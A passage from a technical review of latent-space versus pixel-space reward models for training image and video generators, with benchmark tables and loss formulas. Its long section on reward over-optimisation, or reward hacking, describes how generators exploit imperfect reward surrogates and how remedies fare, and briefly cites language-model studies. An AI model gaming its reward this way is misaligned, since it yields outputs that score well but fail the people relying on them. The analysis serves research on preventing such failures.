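Liu and colleagues warn that a latent reward "may under-emphasize certain pixel-level artifacts", which training could then amplify, but they don't measure this. A latent reward model could in principle detect such artifacts, because the latent determines the whole image through a fixed decoder. But the model would have to learn what the decoder does with unusual latents, and DiNa-LRM's training data, which consist of encoded images, offer little opportunity for that. If a generator produces a latent unlike any of these and the decoder turns it into speckle, nothing in the training data links that latent to a low score. LaSRO is less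 exposed because it learns to match a reward computed on decoded images from the generator itself, although that reward can penalize speckle only if it is still visible after the image is shrunk.

Details that the VAE can't reproduce cause a similar problem. Annotators may prefer a photograph because the small print on a label is sharp. If the decoder always garbles print of that size, the reward model learns to favour sharp print that no generator with this VAE can produce.

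The noise added before scoring may hide as much detail as the VAE's compression does. DiNa-LRM scores an image after mixing 0.4 parts noise with 0.6 parts latent, which would hide faint textures even if the VAE had preserved them perfectly. An easy check would be to add speckle to images and find the noise levels at which DiNa-LRM still scores the clean copies higher.

Pixel-space rewards don't guarantee clean images either. Earlier researchers found high-frequency noise when they optimised through them, and ReFL with HPSv3 lowered SD3-Medium's MUSIQ quality score. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a light pixel-space penalty to a latent reward. This would require backpropagating through the decoder again, though perhaps only for small crops.

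### Video

A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels has 224 million values. Wan2.1's VAE compresses it by a factor of 8 in each spatial dimension and 4 in time, to a latent of about 4.8 million values. This is still more than a 1024 × 1024 image has, and the decoder's intermediate results are far larger.

Mi and colleagues found that ReFL with a pixel-space reward ran out of memory if it decoded all 81 frames. The practical version decodes only the first frame and scores it with PickScore. Their own method, PRFL, scores the latents of the whole clip with PAVRM, whose backbone is the first 8 of Wan2.1's 40 transformer blocks. Each update runs as follows:

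1. Draw a random noise level and run the generator without gradients until it is one step away.
2. Take that step with gradients switched on.
3. Score the noisy latent with PAVRM and follow its gradient back through the single step.
4. Train the generator on real videos with its ordinary denoising loss, which guards against over-optimisation.

The table compares the methods at 480p. Dynamic degree is the share of clips with noticeable motion, and human anatomy is the share of frames without malformed bodies.

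| Method | Input to the reward | Memory (GB) | Seconds per update | Dynamic degree | Human anatomy | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wan2.1 | – | – | – | 68.1 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| Real videos only, no reward | – | – | – | 62.5 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| ReFL with PickScore | First frame, pixels | 55.5 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| PRFL | 81 frames, latents | 66.8 | 51.1 | 76.4 | 89.8 | 89.6 |

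PRFL is 1.42 times faster than the first-frame method, but it uses more memory. The paper's "significant memory savings" are only relative to the full-clip pixel version, which didn't fit in memory. PRFL improved both images of people and motion, and human judges preferred its videos overall across 2,250 paired comparisons. PickScore can't measure motion from one frame, so this compares what is feasible in each space, not rewards given the same information. The overall average also includes PAVRM's scores, which favours PRFL slightly.

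A latent reward can score the noisy early steps of a sampling run, which pixel-space rewards can't easily do. Those steps determine the motion. In one experiment, PRFL's overall average was 89.6 when it trained on the whole run and 85.0 when it trained only on the last third.

PAVRM's accuracy is harder to interpret. On clips from Wan2.1, it scored 84.2%, against 78.8% for VideoAlign, a pixel-space model. But PAVRM, unlike VideoAlign, had trained on thousands of similar clips. VideoAlign scored higher when Cheng and colleagues tested both on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has clips from many generators. The table gives pairwise accuracy without ties.

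| Reward model | Input | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | Pixels | 67.6 | 72.4 |
| VideoAlign | Pixels | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| PAVRM | Latents | 69.2 | 72.1 |
| Reward Lightning | Latents | 86.6 | 78.4 |

Reward Lightning's model scores far higher than the others, but the other latent model, PAVRM, scores lower than VideoAlign on both test sets. Training data and backbones differ in every row. Reward Lightning uses a 14-billion-parameter video generator and about 64,000 training pairs. In 5,000 of these, a sharp many-step video is paired with a blurred one made in one to four steps, and in 12,000, a real video is paired with a generated one.

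The real-versus-generated pairs are so easy that they can dominate the Bradley-Terry loss. Cheng and colleagues therefore cap their score gap at a moving average $\mu$ of the gaps on harder pairs:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\Delta, \mu)\big).$$

An easy pair contributes no gradient once its gap exceeds $\mu$. Accuracy with ties was 72.2% with this cap and 62.2% without it. Leaving out the few-step pairs reduced accuracy to 68.5%, which suggests that a reward model trained only on polished videos may be less reliable for training a distilled generator.

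In training, the Reward Lightning model used 13% less memory and 29% less time than VideoAlign, even though it scored 81 frames at 720p and VideoAlign scored at most one frame. The savings are modest because a 14-billion-parameter reward model takes a lot of memory and compute in any space.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that pixel-space rewards conflict with distillation. Their generator learns from two heads on the same frozen backbone, a reward head and a discriminator trained to tell real videos from generated ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients from the two heads, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and negative when they conflict.

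| Reward during distillation | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Pixel-space, separate network | −0.14 |
| Latent, separate network | −0.06 |
| Latent, shared backbone | 0.41 |

Moving from pixels to latents raised the gradient similarity by only 0.08, and sharing the backbone raised it by another 0.47. Some of that similarity comes from initialization, because the discriminator head starts as a copy of the reward head. The two gradients are therefore identical at the first update and can only diverge afterwards.

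On VBench's image-to-video test, the complete four-step method scored 95.3, compared with 93.3 for DMDR, which combines distillation with a pixel-space reward on the first frame. Adding the latent reward to DMD2, a standard distillation method, gave only 92.7, so the latent space alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage.

The dual latent reward model in DOLLAR is much smaller. Ding and colleagues train it to predict the scores of HPSv2 or PickScore on decoded samples, with the squared error

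$$\big(r(D(z),c) - R(z,c)\big)^2$$

instead of ranked pairs. It is a small convolutional network with a layer that takes in the prompt, and it keeps learning from both real and generated samples while the generator trains.

| Model | Parameters | Memory, forward pass | Memory, backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual latent reward model | 0.76 million | 15.5 MB | 26.3 MB |
| HPSv2 or PickScore | 632 million | 5.9 GB | Over 90 GB |

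The backward pass needs over 3,000 times less memory than the pixel-space gradient. Total memory falls by much less, because HPSv2 still has to run forwards to supply the labels, but training now fits on 80 GB GPUs, which it didn't with the pixel-space gradient. The surrogate network is probably too small to learn human taste from scratch, but it only has to imitate an existing scorer on videos from one generator, which is much easier.

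With HPSv2 as the target, the four-step generator scored 82.6 on VBench, compared with 80.7 for distillation alone and 80.3 for the 50-step teacher. Human judges preferred its videos to those from a policy-gradient version 57.3% of the time, but preferred them to the teacher's only 51.1% of the time. The reward also lowered the videos' diversity score from 2.14 to 1.98. Because the pixel-space gradient didn't fit in memory, these results don't show how much quality is lost through the approximation.

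### Choosing between them

If a method needs only reward values and not their gradients, a pixel-space model is the easier choice. The method doesn't have to backpropagate through the decoder, the same reward model works for every generator, and many scorers already exist. The exception is a search through many candidates that are each generated in one step, because decoding then takes most of the time.

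For gradient-based training on still images, whether a latent reward model is worth training depends largely on the size of the pixel-space model it would replace. A CLIP scorer's gradient usually fits in memory, and training a latent replacement for a single short run may take more compute than it saves. HPSv3 is large enough to make a latent model attractive, especially for a team that will reuse it with several generators from one family. For video, a latent reward is the only practical way to compute a gradient from a whole clip on most hardware.

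If the reward involves counting or reading text, it makes sense to use both a pixel-space scorer and a latent surrogate. The scorer labels decoded samples, and the surrogate learns from those labels and supplies the gradient, as in LaSRO and DOLLAR. The surrogate needs retraining when the VAE changes, but an automatic scorer can produce new labels without annotators.

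## What goes wrong when the generator exploits the surrogate?

A generator that follows a surrogate's gradient can reach ever higher scores while its images get worse. This is reward over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective degrades. It can happen even with a good surrogate. Write the surrogate's score as the target's score plus an error:

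$$R(z,c) = r(D(z),c) + e(z,c).$$

The surrogate's score is the true score plus an error. Gradient ascent can raise this sum by increasing either one, so it tends to find latents that the surrogate overrates. This happens even if the errors average zero. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate adds independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If we pick the image with the highest surrogate score, on average a fifth of the difference between that score and the mean is error.

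When one only chooses among finished images, the errors stay about as large as they were on the training data. Training the generator removes that limit, because each update moves it further from the images that the surrogate learned from. Take a one-number "image" $x$ with

$$r(x) = x - \tfrac{x^2}{4}, \qquad R(x) = x,$$

and suppose that all the surrogate's training images lie between −1 and 1. The target rises throughout that range, so the surrogate ranks every training pair correctly. As gradient ascent increases $x$, the true score climbs too, until it peaks at 1 when $x=2$. By $x=4$ it is back to 0, while the surrogate's score has reached 4. The ripple surrogate failed because of tiny errors close to its data. This one fails because of a large error far from its data, and held-out pairs from the original range can't reveal it.

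New labels can correct the surrogate's gradient. The target prefers the image with the smaller $x$ when two images are near $x=3$, so a surrogate retrained on such pairs has a gradient that points back towards the peak.

Language models show the same pattern. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues compared the score from the reward model used in training with the score from a held-out reference model. The gap between the two scores measures over-optimisation.

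### Errors in the surrogate and errors in the target

A surrogate that imitates an existing scorer, the target, can fail because it ranks images differently from the target or because the target departs from human judgement. Running the target on the generator's new images can distinguish the two. If the surrogate's score has risen but the target's hasn't, the fault is in the surrogate. If both scores have risen but people like the images less, the fault is in the target.

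Updating the surrogate with the target's rankings corrects only the surrogate's own errors. It may even lead the generator to exploit the target's flaws more, since a surrogate that matches the target more closely also reproduces them more closely.

*GDRO* (2026) describes a case in which the target reward itself failed, with no surrogate involved. Flow-GRPO trained a generator on a text-reading reward, and the generator learned to enlarge and straighten the lettering. The reward reached 1.0, but the text crowded out detail and other parts of the prompt. When 21 people compared the optimisation methods, most votes on text accuracy were ties, even though the text reader had scored the methods differently. General image quality had declined.

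Preference models have flaws of this kind too. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image that scores highly but violates details of the prompt, made by a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps. Su, Wang and colleagues, who developed CrossPairs, found that training on HPSv3 pushed a generator towards photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces. When prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator produced a realistic portrait on a black one. A perfect latent copy of HPSv3 would presumably lead to the same portraits.

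A reward model trained directly on human labels, such as DiNa-LRM, has no intermediate target, so the only error that matters is its disagreement with human judgement. But updating it requires new human labels.

### The noise that motivated a latent proxy

An early argument for putting a surrogate between a reward and a generator came from Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*. They distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 into a latent consistency model and added a reward to the distillation loss:

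$$L = L_{\text{distil}} - \beta\, r(D(\hat z), c),$$

where $\hat z$ is the student's one-step prediction of the clean latent and $\beta$ here is the weight of the reward. When they followed ImageReward's gradient directly, the generated images filled with high-frequency noise.

Their remedy was a latent proxy reward model. It starts with CLIP's text encoder and a new latent encoder, which they pretrained from scratch by CLIP's method. During distillation, each iteration provides three latents for one prompt: the encoded real image, the student's prediction, and the prediction of the student's slowly updated copy. These form three pairs. For each pair, the target's score difference gives a win probability $q$ and the proxy's gives $p$. The proxy learns by minimising

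$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

summed over the pairs. This is zero when the probabilities agree. The student then follows the proxy's gradient, and the target only supplies scores, as in LaSRO.

The table gives results for four-step generation. The HPSv2.1 scores are averages over the benchmark's four image styles, and FID compares the generated images with photographs from the MS-COCO dataset.

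| Reward | Gradient from | HPSv2.1 | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| ImageReward | Reward itself | 31.7 | 42.7 |
| ImageReward | Latent proxy | 26.9 | 17.2 |
| PickScore | Reward itself | 29.1 | 22.0 |
| PickScore | Latent proxy | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| HPSv2.1 | Reward itself | 34.0 | 25.1 |
| HPSv2.1 | Latent proxy | 28.2 | 17.5 |

With the proxy, the visible noise disappeared and FID fell below that of plain distillation, but the proxy gave only about 40% to 60% of the gain in HPSv2.1. Some of its benefit may therefore come from weaker optimisation, and a direct run with a smaller $\beta$ might have had a similar effect. Li and colleagues don't compare the two methods at equal reward.

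A proxy could plausibly filter out noise for several reasons. Learning only from comparisons doesn't require it to copy every sharp bump in the target's gradient, and its gradient reaches the latent without passing through the target's downsampling step or the decoder. Every iteration also compares the student's output with a real image, which could pull the student towards natural textures. Continual updating is a less likely explanation, because if the target doesn't penalise the noise, its new labels can't train the proxy to penalise it.

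The noisy ImageReward run scored 31.7 on HPSv2.1, so HPSv2.1 evidently didn't penalise the noise much. Li and colleagues suspect that shrinking the image before scoring hides the noise, and recommend reward models without this step. But shrinking can't be the whole cause, because HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore (CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its caption) also shrink images to 224 pixels, and none produced this noise even with an extremely large $\beta$. HPSv2.1 produced repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore produced muted colours, and CLIPScore produced images with the words of the prompt written in them.

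The LaSRO experiments also suggest that the noise isn't inevitable. Jia and colleagues did not see it, even when they used ImageReward's own gradient. They attribute this to fine-tuning the generator after distillation instead of adding the reward during distillation. That may be right, but their experiments also used a different generator, a different reward weight and a cap on high scores, and nobody has run a comparison that changes only when the reward is added.

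The target reward can also fail to match human preferences. On one set of prompts, people preferred the CLIPScore-trained generator to plain distillation 81.7% of the time, but preferred the HPSv2.1-trained generator only 69.0% of the time, even though it scored far higher on HPSv2.1 (34.0 compared with 27.5). Both generators were trained directly on the reward's gradient, and the human evaluation didn't include the versions trained with a proxy.

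### A video generator and a frozen latent reward

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in video, using the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 as the generator. The reward model takes features from the generator's eighth transformer block, pools them with an attention module and turns them into a score with a small network. The team first trains the reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then freezes it and trains the generator to raise the reward model's score.

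When the reward was the only training objective, it climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur at update 15, developed a grid pattern by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. The next run added the ordinary denoising loss on dataset videos to keep the generator close to the data. "Spread" in the table is the typical distance between neighbouring generated videos in the reward model's feature space, divided by the same distance for real videos.

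| Updates | Reward in training | Clips with noticeable motion (%) | Imaging quality | Score of real videos | Score of generated videos | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The anchor slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. By update 1,000, most of the generated videos had almost no motion, and their features covered a smaller region of the reward model's feature space. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, only 1.3% of nearest-neighbour pairs in that space matched a real video with a generated one. The generator was now producing videos in a region where the reward model had no training data and gave uniformly high scores.

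The damage varied between runs. In another anchored run, motion was almost unchanged after 500 updates but imaging quality had fallen to 60.0.

These results may exaggerate the danger of freezing a reward model. The reward head takes its features from the generator's backbone, so freezing the reward freezes only the head. Updating the generator also changes how the reward model represents a video, so training can raise the score without improving the video. PRFL also kept its latent reward model fixed, and it improved motion and anatomy when training also included real videos. Su, Han and colleagues argue that latent rewards are especially easy to exploit because no decoder separates them from the generator and the gradient passes through only one denoising step. They don't test a pixel-space reward under the same conditions, so this remains a hypothesis.

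### Training the reward model alongside the generator

CoRe, the method that the paper proposes, updates the reward head up to ten times for every generator update. Each head update uses three latents for the same prompt at the same noise level: the preferred video $z^+$ and the rejected video $z^-$ from a dataset pair, and a fresh video $\hat z$ from the generator. The loss is

$$L_R = -\log\sigma\big(R(z^+) - R(\hat z)\big) - 0.5\log\sigma\big(R(z^+) - R(z^-)\big).$$

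The left-hand term trains the head to score the preferred dataset video above the generated one. On its own, this term could turn the head into a detector that recognises generated videos by harmless artefacts. The right-hand term requires the head to keep ranking dataset videos by quality.

The generator then takes one step on

$$L_G = \max\big(0,\, R(z^+) - R(\hat z)\big) + \lambda_k\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(\hat z) - h(z^+)\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)\right] + \lambda_f L_{\text{denoise}},$$

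where $h$ is the reward model's pooled feature vector, scaled to length 1, and $s$ sets the width of the kernel. The reward term disappears once the generated video scores as high as its dataset counterpart, which happened in 44% of generator steps. The kernel term pulls the features of the two videos together, and the denoising loss is the usual anchor.

LaSRO's updates use a target reward to rank the generator's new images, but CoRe has no target reward and always labels the generated video as the loser, even when it is better than the dataset video. This is closer to adversarial training than to imitating a scorer, and it ties the generator to the quality of the dataset.

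The table compares checkpoints on VBench. The average covers six measures, including background consistency and smoothness. The step counts include periods when only the reward head was training.

| Training | Step | Motion | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.1 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| Frozen reward | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 96.9 | 80.6 |
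| Updated reward, fixed score target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| Updated reward, fixed score target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 97.5 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 92.9 | 84.1 |

Updating the reward model wasn't enough to prevent exploitation. With a fixed score target of 0.9 and no kernel term, motion first rose and then collapsed. Subject consistency improved during the collapse because the subject looks almost the same in every frame of a nearly still video.

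CoRe's complete objective avoided this in the runs shown. It raised the total score on the full VBench test from 83.96 to 84.92, and training took about eight H100 GPU-hours. The kernel term accounts for much of the motion, apparently because it leads the generator to copy camera and object movement from the matched dataset video.

By the published schedule, CoRe's generator had received at most 300 updates by step 600, compared with 550 for the collapsed run at step 750, so the comparison doesn't establish long-run stability. The appendix also lists two complete CoRe runs at step 600 whose six measures average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model's 81.4. The paper doesn't explain why these differ from the 84.1 in its main comparison. It has no human ratings, which would help to settle whether the extra motion makes up for the loss in imaging quality.

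### Unrequested people and anime

DiNa-LRM's problems appeared in long image runs. At first, its score rose with PickScore, which the training didn't optimise. As training continued, PickScore stalled or fell, while DiNa-LRM's score fluctuated or levelled off. Liu and colleagues found that the generator added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph.

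The failures Liu and colleagues show come from step 780 of a run with Flow-GRPO-Fast, a policy-gradient method. It doesn't use the reward model's gradient, so a misleading gradient can't have caused them. The scores themselves were biased, and Liu and colleagues observed that the reward model tended to favour images with people. The 150-update ReFL run, which did use the gradient, showed no obvious over-optimisation, but it may have been too short for any to appear.

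HPSv3's attractive faces and DiNa-LRM's unrequested people look like related failures. Both models learned from HPDv3, so the bias may come from that dataset. If so, switching from pixels to latents wouldn't remove it.

### How well do the remedies work?

Online updates are the best-supported correction for the surrogate's own errors. LaSRO reached a lower ImageReward score with a frozen surrogate, and TDM-R1 improved text rendering faster with an updated one. CoRe's collapsed runs show that the generator still needs a sensible objective when the surrogate is updated. Updates also need informative labels. The surrogate learns more about a new image when the target ranks it than when it is automatically labeled as worse than a dataset video.

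A penalty for moving away from the original model limits both kinds of error but doesn't eliminate them. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution weights each image's original probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so overrating an image by $e$ multiplies its weight by an extra $\exp(e/\beta)$. Suppose one image in a million has a speckled texture and the surrogate overrates such images by 5 points. With $\beta=1$, they become about 150 times as common but remain rare. With $\beta=0.25$, the factor is nearly 500 million, and speckled images make up most of the output.

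In CoRe's frozen-reward runs, the anchor delayed the damage but didn't stop it. Liu and colleagues likewise report that anchors and KL penalties delay over-optimisation, though they give no measurements. The most encouraging long run is in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), which trained SD3.5-Medium with Flow-GRPO and a KL weight of 0.4. After three times the usual training, colour saturation was within 1.4% of the original model's, and diversity was 94% of the original model's. Human raters also preferred the trained model's images to the original's. But the experiment also used a new reward, based on a multimodal model's comparisons of image pairs, so these results can't be attributed to the KL penalty alone.

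The evidence for clipping depends on what sets the limit. LaSRO caps scores at a moving percentile, which rises as the generator improves, so it damps extreme scores but sets no final limit on them. Jia and colleagues found that the cap stabilised training but didn't report an ablation. CoRe's limit is the score of a matched dataset video. From the same starting checkpoint, 100 generator updates with this limit left 69.4% of clips with noticeable motion, compared with 56.9% with a fixed target. A limit tied to real data seems the better design, at least until the generator surpasses that data.

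Combining rewards makes sense when they fail in different ways. Li and colleagues found that over-optimising preference models sacrificed prompt matching for looks, while over-optimising CLIPScore did the reverse, so each could restrain the other. There is little direct evidence that this works for image surrogates. When RG-OPD used an ImageReward head alongside its HPSv3 head on SD3-Medium, both scores rose slightly, but MUSIQ, an independent quality measure, fell slightly. For language models, researchers often propose ensembles, which average several reward models or penalise their disagreement. Ensembles can catch errors that differ between networks, but a bias in the shared training data would affect every member.

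Early stopping is the easiest remedy, and Jia and colleagues used a version of it when they chose checkpoints by FID. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this halts training before collapse but doesn't remove the causes. Early stopping also works only if the held-out metric detects the failure. HPSv2.1 did not detect ImageReward's noise, and subject-consistency scores improved as CoRe's comparison videos froze. Simple image statistics are a useful supplement. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness across KL strengths, because reward hacking can push these to extremes. These statistics would not detect an unrequested person, so someone still has to look at the images.

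### Does pairwise accuracy predict the outcome?

Most of the direct evidence comes from language models, and it suggests that a reward model's accuracy is weakly linked to the performance of the model trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores for one group of nine reward models ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the language models trained on them with PPO, a policy-gradient method, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better PPO result than the highest-scoring one. But it was the worst at picking the best of several finished answers, which fits the earlier point that selection depends more directly on correct ranking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations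 of only 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and results after PPO.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model gives the initial model's outputs nearly equal scores, however accurately it ranks them. This result doesn't carry over directly to surrogate gradients, because rescaling can enlarge a small gradient, although it can't correct the gradient's direction.

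The image results also show that a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs leaves out much of what matters for training a generator. HPSv3 and the CrossPairs model are about equally accurate on ImageReward's pairs, yet Su, Wang and colleagues got better GenEval results by training with the CrossPairs model. Their tests of counting and position had also favoured that model, so those tests were a better guide to the training results than accuracy was. Likewise, training with DiNa-LRM raised PickScore faster than training with HPSv3, although HPSv3 is more accurate.

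The loss used to train the reward model can matter too. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares a reward model trained on Bradley-Terry pairs with one trained on absolute human scores. Both covered aesthetics and texture and used images from the same pool of generators. The model trained on absolute scores led to images with finer texture and fewer artefacts. This is a reason to keep a target's numerical scores when available, instead of reducing them to wins and losses.

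The evidence closest to latent surrogates is a small comparison by Su, Han and colleagues. They built reward models on four blocks of Wan2.1 and counted how many generator updates it took before fewer than 30% of clips had noticeable motion.

| Block | Updates before motion collapsed | Correlation between score and imaging quality | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4 |
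| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2 |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6 |

Accuracy only partly predicted how long a reward model lasted. The most accurate model lasted longest, but block 16 was more accurate than block 4 and failed sooner. Correlation with imaging quality, measured on generated videos, correctly ranked all four models by how long they lasted. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the result favours testing a surrogate on the generator's own output and repeating the test as that output changes.
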